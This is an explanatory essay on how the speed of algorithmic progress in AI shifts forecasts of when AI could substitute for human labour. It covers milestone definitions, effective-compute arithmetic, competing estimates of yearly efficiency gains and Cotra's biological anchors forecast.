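# How the speed of algorithmic research affects when AI can substitute for human labour

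## What it means for AI to substitute for labour, and what sets the date

AI substitutes for human labour when a program or a robot does work that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do. Software has taken over single tasks for decades. AI forecasters ask when AI could take over all tasks, and the answer depends largely on algorithmic research, the search for better methods of training and running AI systems. Better methods let a company build a more capable system with the same computing power, so a system of a given ability arrives sooner and costs less to run. Algorithmic research is also mostly desk work, so it may be automated early. If AI takes over part of it, the pace of research starts to depend on how capable AI already is.

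A forecast of when AI will substitute for human labour means little unless its author specifies which work AI will do, and whether the date is when AI could do that work or when it will have replaced the people who do it now.

### Cognitive work and physical work

Most forecasts concern cognitive tasks. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines these as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that happens in the human brain. This includes nearly all office work, and also the part of a plumber's job that involves looking at a pipe and making sense of it, but not the manual work. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so "20% of cognitive tasks" means a fifth of the value of such work. Davidson acknowledges that using a fixed year is a simplification, because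 new tasks keep appearing and AI will add to them.

A broader definition of substitution includes physical work. Robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings, according to *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, unlike nursing and general repair. But robots can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.

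Some writers think the gap between the two targets is small. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. The argument depends on somebody supplying the machinery. A company can copy a finished program at once, but every robot has to be built, which takes a factory and materials. Anthropic's cost figure suggests that building robots is a serious obstacle even where they have the skill to do the work.

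"Full automation" means the point at which AI can do every task in a stated set, whether or not anyone has yet put it to use. The set might be AI research, all cognitive work or the whole economy, which are very different targets.

### Being able to do the work, and having taken it over

After an AI does a task well in a demonstration, several steps remain before a firm stops employing a person for it. Davidson uses the word "readily" to mark one of them. AI can readily perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows around it, and could finish within one year if they made it a priority. For example, a model might assess insurance claims accurately, but AI cannot readily do the job if an insurer would need three years to rebuild its records before the model could use them. AI can readily do it if the rebuilding would take eight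 months and pay for itself, even if the insurer never starts.

Davidson counts a task as automated only when AI can perform it and there is enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it would take to replace every human who does the task. One system that occupies a whole data centre could do a lawyer's work without automating the legal profession. In Davidson's simulations, the second condition seldom delays automation, because developers who can train such a system usually have ample computing power to run it.

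Neither word implies that anyone has lost a job. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson distinguishes growth in what AI can do from growth in its effect on the world. Davidson weakly expects the effect to grow more slowly, as long as AI systems do what people intend. New technologies have typically taken decades to noticeably affect economic growth. Workers and organisations that could be replaced will try to block the change, and people will hesitate to hand decisions to machines, even reliable ones. Davidson expects much shorter delays within AI research, where regulation applies less and laboratories have strong reasons to use their own systems. A laboratory might also keep its best systems for research and release them all at once later, which would delay the effect but then make it very fast.

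The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan puts more weight on the delay. In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no milestone companies reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he takes seriously the possibility of AI that improves itself. A reader could accept all of this argument and still expect AI to become *able* to do all the work quite soon. Much apparent disagreement about dates arises because some people are predicting when AI will be able to do the work and others are predicting when it will actually replace workers.

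Test scores are a poor guide to either date, because developers sometimes train systems towards a particular test and test designers favour tasks that a computer can grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used tasks closer to a real job. They gave AI systems work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65% on average. In an earlier trial, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher picked three tasks that colleagues had done, and the AI agents of the time failed all of them. Even a system that scores 65% is some way from replacing anybody, since a person may still have to find and fix what it got wrong.

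### The named milestones

According to *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026), the definition of powerful AI matters more the sooner someone expects it to arrive, and for a person who expects it within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has collected rival definitions of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), including OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and others that set a profit threshold. The milestones below have firmer definitions and are ordered roughly from the narrowest range of work to the widest. Transformative AI comes last because it is defined by its effects.

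- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe the milestone for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), from the same group, is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
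- Davidson's AGI is AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many narrower ones working together.
- Full economic automation is the point at which AI, with robots, can do every task in the economy, physical work included.
- Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one.

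TED-AI and Davidson's AGI are similar, but neither definition fully includes the other. TED-AI sets a higher standard, requiring a system to match top experts rather than competent professionals, but its practical test covers a narrower range of work. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a system passes if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A plumber's visual assessment of a pipe counts as cognitive work for Davidson but falls outside this test because the job can't be done remotely. The system must be able to do any tenth of those remote jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

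Transformative AI fits the scale badly because it is defined by its effects. A system that could do every job would not qualify while it sat unused, and a much more limited system might qualify if its effects were large enough. In 2016, Karnofsky presented Open Philanthropy's term as more inclusive than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". The bar is still very high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than those that followed the Black Death or the two world wars.

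Cotra grades how thoroughly AI has taken over a field by asking what would happen to output if the humans left. In every large industry so far, output would fall to nothing. A field reaches "adequacy" when AI alone could make at least some progress, "parity" when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as is already true in chess. A SAR is somewhat beyond parity on this scale, because it is compared with a team of the world's best researchers rather than the company's actual staff. Cotra applies these grades to AI research and to AI production, meaning the chips, factories and power stations behind AI systems, and expects these two fields to determine how quickly AI takes over all the others.

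Forecasters distinguish between milestones in AI's ability to substitute for human labour. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), which covers a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, reports one estimate from Erdil for AI more competent than any human expert and another for full automation.

### Training compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Most of the forecasting models use computation as the common unit for comparing these targets with what AI can do now. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets an AI system reach the same capability with less computation. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year.

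Suppose a developer trained its best model in the base year with 10^24 FLOP. Some years later it trains a new model with ten times as much, 10^25 FLOP, and researchers have since found methods that need only a third of the computation for the same result. The new model has thirty times the effective compute of the old one, because matching it with the old methods would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Because such factors quickly become enormous, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Factors multiply, while orders of magnitude add. Ten times the compute is one order of magnitude and a threefold gain in efficiency is about half of one, so together they make about one and a half. Davidson also splits training compute into what a dollar buys and how many dollars the developer spends:

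effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms therefore all move a developer towards the same goal, and their growth rates add up.

The middle step of this calculation is less certain than it looks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways of observing algorithmic progress: the fall in the compute that a fixed capability requires, and the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute. Turning the second into a multiplier requires an assumption about how much compute a gain in capability is worth. The multiplier can also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance that the old one reaches with C. If a method saves half the compute in a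 small run and nine-tenths in a very large one, efficiency will seem to improve as developers train larger models, even in a year when nobody has found a better method.

Some gains come after the main training run, when developers teach a model to reason at greater length or to use tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts these gains as a further multiplier on top of effective training compute. Two authors who agree on the facts can therefore give different growth rates for "effective compute", depending on whether they include these gains.

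Davidson's framework also rests on a larger assumption, that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020 and that research only reduces this amount. If AGI needs a discovery that no amount of compute can replace, the distance is infinite until someone makes that discovery. Cotra's earlier *Biological Anchors* report, on which Davidson built, assigned some probability to that case.

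### Distance, speed and feedback

Any forecast of when AI can substitute for human labour depends on how much effective compute that requires, how fast effective compute is growing, and whether AI itself will change that growth rate.

Davidson's rule of thumb for the first two is that time roughly equals distance divided by average speed. The distance is the hardest to estimate. Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. Comparisons of brain size and ability in people and animals suggest about two orders of magnitude, while the improvement of language models with scale suggests about five. The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates from the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

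In an invented example, AI is four orders of magnitude away from substituting for human labour, with compute contributing 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms 0.2. Substitution is then eight years away. If algorithmic progress doubles, the wait falls to a little under six years. If it halves, the wait rises to ten years, and if it stops, to just over thirteen. Doubling algorithmic progress does not halve the wait because compute, which supplied more than half of the original yearly progress, does not speed up.

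This is the direct way research speed matters, and it works quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers can use a better training algorithm in their very next training run, and that running models more efficiently lowers costs immediately. When models are cheaper to run, developers can also run more copies, which brings forward the date at which AI could automate a task rather than just perform it.

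The indirect route is through AI that does research. Davidson considers a case where AI automates half the tasks in a field. People can then concentrate on the other half, with twice as many working on each task, and output doubles if the AIs at least keep up with them. With far more AIs than people, output could rise further, to perhaps eight times the original level, but no higher, because it is limited by the tasks people still do. The same reasoning applies to a research laboratory, although the boost fades as faster research uses up the easier ideas.

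AI can also change the speed through investment. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, investment adds to effective compute, which allows AI to automate more labour, and the resulting growth pays for more investment. This loop runs through the whole economy, whereas the loop through research can run inside a single company. A SAR could therefore greatly affect the date of full economic automation while doing only a tiny share of the world's work.

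Researchers disagree about how strong the research loop would be. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models it as two kinds of improvement, in the share of research tasks that AI can do at all and in how much research each unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If only the yield improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck, and if only the share grows, a fixed stock of chips is spread more thinly across tasks. Progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people only if both improve fast enough. The model leaves out another constraint, experiment compute, which is the computing power researchers use to test ideas. The AI Futures Project includes it and finds that better automated coding matters less and less over time, because researchers have programs ready but must wait for chips to test them on.

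## How fast AI algorithms improve

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress run from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the threefold rate, a developer needs a third as much compute to reach the same level of capability one year later. The range, about 0.5 to 1.8 orders of magnitude a year, is too wide for a useful forecast. Much of the gap arises because researchers use the same term for different things. Some measure how quickly the best methods improve, while others measure how quickly anyone can reproduce an existing system. They also disagree about whether better training data counts as algorithmic progress.

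### Inferring a rate from finished models

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains algorithmic efficiency with a curve of capability against training compute. Using more compute moves a developer up the curve. A better method shifts the curve to the left, because each level of capability takes less compute, and the size of that shift is the efficiency gain. Nobody can observe this gain directly, and developers seldom retrain old models with new methods, so researchers have to reconstruct the curves from the models companies happened to release.

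One approach is to fit a scaling relation that includes time. It starts from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before any later refinement. In simplified form:

loss = E + K × (C × e^(gt))^(−a)

C is training compute and t is years since the starting date. E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, K and a describe how the rest of the loss falls as compute grows, and g is the rate of algorithmic progress. Compute and time appear only in the product C·e^(gt), so a year of progress lowers the loss exactly as much as multiplying compute by e^g. If the fit gives g = 1.1, a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as tripling compute.

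In 2024, Ho and colleagues fitted a fuller version, with separate terms for model size and amount of data, to language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold reduction each year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). Later authors still treat the paper as the standard reference, but its result now mostly describes past progress, because it covers only pretraining and its data end before developers began to get large gains from the later stages of training.

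Loss is also a poor guide to which jobs a model can do. Benchmarks are a better guide, but a single benchmark is useful only for a short time. Two weak models can both score zero on it even if one is much better than the other, and within a few years the strongest models all score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by estimating an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark on one numerical scale. Two models can then be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. Making these estimates requires no assumption about how ability depends on time or compute.

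*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. This rate comes from a second step, which combines the ability scores with data on how much compute went into each frontier model to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software. This step is harder than the first because the data contain few cases that separate the effect of the date from the effect of the compute. Newer frontier models have nearly always used more compute than older ones.

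Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found a way to hold algorithms still. Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. They assume that it depends only on effective compute. If γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more effective compute, then

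growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

with all growth rates in logarithms. METR's data give the growth of the time horizon and Epoch AI's give the growth of compute, which leaves γ. To estimate it, they used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ greatly in compute but share nearly the same training methods, so differences in ability within a family must come from compute. The estimate of γ was about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute makes the time horizon a little under three times as long.

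METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. With γ at 0.45, that growth requires about fourteen times more effective compute each year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), says the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. The remaining factor, roughly 3.4, must come from better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues calculate 3.5, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37.

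The result is very sensitive to γ. The same rough calculation would give more than a sevenfold improvement a year if γ were 0.35, and little more than twofold if it were 0.55. The fit also flattens for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text instead of giving the larger ones more. Adjusting for this improves the fit. The estimate usefully includes every stage of training and tracks something close to paid work, but Whitfill and colleagues warn against generalising from two model families. They use the same framework to forecast how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay longer time horizons.

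### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' capability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached or exceeded that level with less compute than any earlier model had. The compute required fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year.

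This rate of catching up tracks how much compute other companies need to reach a level after the first company gets there. The first company may use far more compute than necessary. Suppose it reaches a new level with 10^26 FLOP, when the best methods of the day would have needed only 2 × 10^25. A year later methods are three times better, and a careful rival needs about 7 × 10^24. The compute required has fallen fifteenfold, but algorithms have improved only threefold. The other factor of five comes from avoiding the first company's waste, a saving that cannot be repeated.

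A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the estimate. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expects that the estimate would be similar to earlier ones without these models, but did not recalculate it, and accepts that the compute needed to train a model as capable as Grok 3 fell sharply. Still, the objection makes it hard to treat 60× per year as the rate at which methods improve.

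Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, widens the gap further. The new model can reach a high level with little training compute because another company has already used the compute needed for most of the learning. This saving counts fully towards a catch-up rate, but distillation helps a company at the frontier much less, because it has no stronger model to learn from. Reasoning models also complicate the comparison because they do more of their computation when someone uses them. If a model needs less training but far more computation per answer, the reduction in training compute overstates its gain in efficiency.

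| Study | Level held fixed | Models | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining loss | Language models, 2012–2023 | about 3× (1.8× to 5.3×) | 0.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Score on a common scale | Frontier models | about 6× | 0.8 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | Non-Chinese models in METR's data | about 3.5× (1.9× to 37×) | 0.5 |
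| MIRI | Artificial Analysis score | Cheapest models to reach each level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 1.2 to 1.8 |

### What counts as an algorithm

Better training data lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so most studies count it as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes data quality alongside algorithms and training techniques. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the contribution of data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, improvements in data over the six years cut the compute required by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

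The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The recipes alone give only 1.2-fold a year. Two researchers could therefore report very different rates from the same experiment, depending on whether they include the gain from data.

Patel and Han doubt that the split would look the same in a large model, because a small model has little spare capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost any text. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of what the recipes achieved. As training runs grow, memory runs out, calculations become unstable and training slows sharply. Much research on model design has gone into removing these obstacles so that developers could use more compute.

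*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, argues that keeping chips busy becomes harder as they get faster and as developers link more of them together. If a company's engineers work hard all year just to keep its chips running at the same percentage of their theoretical speed, an outsider will record zero algorithmic progress and a large increase in compute. The standard accounts therefore credit compute with some of the work of researchers and engineers.

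Post-training, the stage after pretraining, causes the largest disagreement in recent data. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

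Studies that measure progress by loss completely miss the gains from reinforcement learning. Studies that use benchmark scores include them but may overstate the contribution of algorithms, because reinforcement learning uses its own compute. If a researcher's compute figures cover only pretraining, all of the improvement from o1 to o3 will look like a better method. Reinforcement learning seems to have had a large effect on overall progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

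### Gains that grow with scale

Under the scaling relation with a time term, a better method saves the same fraction of compute in training runs of every size. This is false for some important methods. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls with training compute C as C^(−0.06) for an old method and as C^(−0.08) for a new one. To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs compute proportional to C^(0.06/0.08), or C^0.75. The factor by which the new method reduces compute therefore grows as C^0.25, so it becomes ten times larger when training runs become 10,000 times larger.

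*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, found this pattern in the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the period's main innovations from small models, they could explain a factor of less than ten, and adding other innovations from the literature kept the total under a hundred. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* summarises the work as showing that the gap between the two designs widens as models grow. Methods for small models have therefore improved much more slowly than threefold a year, which fits the 1.9-fold rate implied by Patel and Han's small models.

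In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sort methods by whether their benefit depends on the scale of compute. A compute-independent advance gives a similar gain at every scale, while a compute-dependent one helps little or even harms performance in small runs but helps a great deal in large ones. They measure this benefit as compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs for the same performance. When they trained small language models with and without several methods, three compute-independent advances (layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention) together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew.

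One estimate, based on published results in machine translation, is that the transformer reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 20 to 50. The original transformer needed 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match a rival system that had used 7.7 × 10^19, and a larger version matched a rival that had used about fifty times as much compute.

Sanderson and colleagues' main modern example is DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips because of US export controls. Training it took 2.788 million hours of chip time. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours, roughly eleven times as many, on more powerful chips. DeepSeek used several new methods, including a mixture of experts. This design divides part of the network into many specialised sections and uses only a few of them for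 each piece of text, so the model can be very large without needing much more computation per word. In a small model, the overhead of choosing between sections can outweigh the benefit. Sanderson and colleagues think the largest gains appear above about 10^23 FLOP.

The elevenfold figure is rough because the two companies used different chips and data, and DeepSeek combined several innovations. The baseline is also one of the two models that may have inflated MIRI's estimate. A cleaner comparison, between a mixture-of-experts model and a conventional one with the same computation per word, showed a sevenfold saving.

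DeepSeek came close to the frontier with relatively few chips by using better methods in DeepSeek-V3, so progress does not depend entirely on having the most compute. But the methods that helped most work best in large runs, and DeepSeek still had enough compute for a large run. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of efficiency gains so far. That number depends heavily on a single invention, since nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and designs derived from it. The team also tested only small models, judged them by pretraining loss and left out post-training.

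Scale dependence distorts a measured rate of progress more when compute has grown more between a method's discovery and the measurement. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Based on their scaling curve, the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, a gain of about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, so the gain at constant compute would be 2.5×.

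The difference is small because compute only tripled between the two models. Compute grew far more over the eleven years that Ho and colleagues studied, so the distortion could be much greater. Davidson guesses that AI companies make the comparison every few months and that their internal figures are therefore nearly right, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

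In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post notes that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" models. Outsiders mostly have to estimate how much compute a company used, and public estimates have typically been too high.

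Kaplan gives no yearly rate, but "dominated" implies a minimum one if it means that algorithms supply more than half of the growth in effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms must then improve more than fourfold a year. At threefold their share is 44%, and at sixfold it is 56%. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, puts the share of algorithms in overall AI progress at perhaps 60% or 80%, with spending on data counted separately. Even 60% would require algorithms to improve at least eightfold a year, unless compute has been growing more slowly than fourfold, as it may have at Anthropic. A company's algorithms can also improve unusually fast, and Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

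The disclosure also affects the outside estimates, which depend on public figures for training compute. If those figures were too high by the same factor every year, the measured rate of progress would still be right. But if they were accurate in 2023 and three times too high by 2026, outsiders would have mistaken a threefold gain in efficiency for extra compute. If they measured progress of sixfold a year, the true rate would be almost ninefold. Kaplan's statement is a reason to favour the upper part of the frontier estimates, although Anthropic has not released enough data to calculate a new one.

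*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs also lower loss, so this is not a sevenfold rise in the rate of algorithmic progress. Capability measures have not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers do not agree on why. Still, rates measured on models up to 2025 may already be too low for the leading companies, especially since AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago.

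### Choosing a rate for a forecast

A forecast of when AI will first be able to do some kind of work should use the frontier rate, because there is not yet a model capable of that work to copy or distil. Threefold to sixfold a year is the best-supported range for the years up to 2025, and Kaplan's statement makes the upper half more plausible than the lower. Genewein and colleagues multiply a threefold rate by 1.5-fold annual growth in hardware performance per dollar and 2.5-fold annual growth in spending. Effective compute then grows about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. With a sixfold rate, it would grow more than twentyfold. A forecaster whose estimate already includes post-training should not add a separate multiplier for it, since that would count the same gains twice.

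The catch-up rate can be used to estimate how soon a smaller company, or a country with few chips, could match an existing system. Even then, the sixtyfold figure is likely to hold only for the first year or so after an inefficient model reaches a new level. The catch-up rate is the wrong number for predicting when a model will first reach a new level.

To forecast how far research could go with fixed compute, a forecaster needs a rate measured at constant compute. Davidson's correction would lower the frontier rate somewhat. The 1.9-fold rate from Patel and Han's small models is probably too low for this purpose, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would still train at a scale where the transformer and the mixture of experts bring gains. But it would not get the extra gains that these methods used to bring each time training runs grew.

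Whether AI can replace everyone in an occupation depends partly on the cost of running a model, which training efficiency alone does not determine. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen faster since 2023, by a factor of five to ten a year in one analysis and thirteen in another. Part of that fall comes from competition between suppliers, so algorithms have improved more slowly than prices have fallen.

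## The arrival date when the pace of progress is taken as given

The simplest way to turn a rate of progress into a date is to assume that the rate never changes. Suppose AI needs G more orders of magnitude of effective compute before it can do some stated set of work. Training compute multiplies by c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a, so effective compute gains log10 c + log10 a orders of magnitude a year. By Davidson's rule of distance over speed, the waiting time in years is

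T = G / (log10 c + log10 a)

Davidson's central guesses imply a gap of about six orders of magnitude between AI that can readily perform 1% of tasks and AI that can perform all of them. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the yearly gain is 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude, and closing the gap takes about 5.6 years. If algorithms improve sixfold, it takes about 4.3 years. If they improve 1.7-fold, which is half the threefold rate in logarithmic terms, it takes about 7.1 years. With no algorithmic progress, it takes 10 years.

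Halving the rate of algorithmic progress therefore adds only 1.6 years to this wait. It would add more if the gap were larger or compute grew more slowly.

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Yearly growth of compute | Wait with algorithms at 3× a year | Wait at half that rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4× | 5.6 years | 7.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 12 | 4× | 11.1 years | 14.3 years | 3.2 years |
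| 6 | 1.5× | 9.2 years | 14.5 years | 5.3 years |
| 6 | none | 12.6 years | 25.1 years | 12.6 years |

Halving the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the wait only in the last case, where algorithms are the sole source of progress. The delays also aren't additive. Starting from the first case, cutting compute growth to 1.5-fold delays arrival by 3.6 years and halving algorithmic progress delays it by 1.6, but doing both delays it by 8.9.

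### The biological anchors report

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known forecast of this kind. She estimated when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. She used a probability distribution over the compute that such a model would need with 2020 methods, rather than one value for G.

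Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra used the human brain as evidence that some finite amount of compute is enough. Most of her weight went to estimates of this form:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Her central value was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. She put it at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples a network with P parameters needs.

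The effective horizon length, H, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word requires very little, while learning to plan far ahead might require subjective years for each example. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Across that range, the training compute required rises from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP.

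She divided this family into three ranges of H and added three anchors of other kinds. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's summary of her report. The halving time is how long she expected it to take for better algorithms to halve the requirement.

| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years |
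| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H up to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 3 years |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H up to about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H up to about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | 2 years |
| Evolution | All neural computation since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years |

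Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. She also capped algorithmic progress, with limits ranging from two orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor to five for the evolution anchor. She reasoned that researchers have less room to reduce a requirement that is already low (quoted in Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*).

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She assumed a billion-dollar training run in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The result was about an 8% chance that a developer could afford to train a transformative model by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

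Her probabilities for 2036 varied widely with her assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists them as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive ones. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she had come to think that automating most AI research would count as transformative, and that a less capable model could do it.

### What later measurements did to the forecast

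Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models to the level that the AlexNet network had reached in 2012. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that level, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving time because, she reasoned, researchers can work directly towards a narrow task with a clear benchmark but cannot yet do that for a transformative model.

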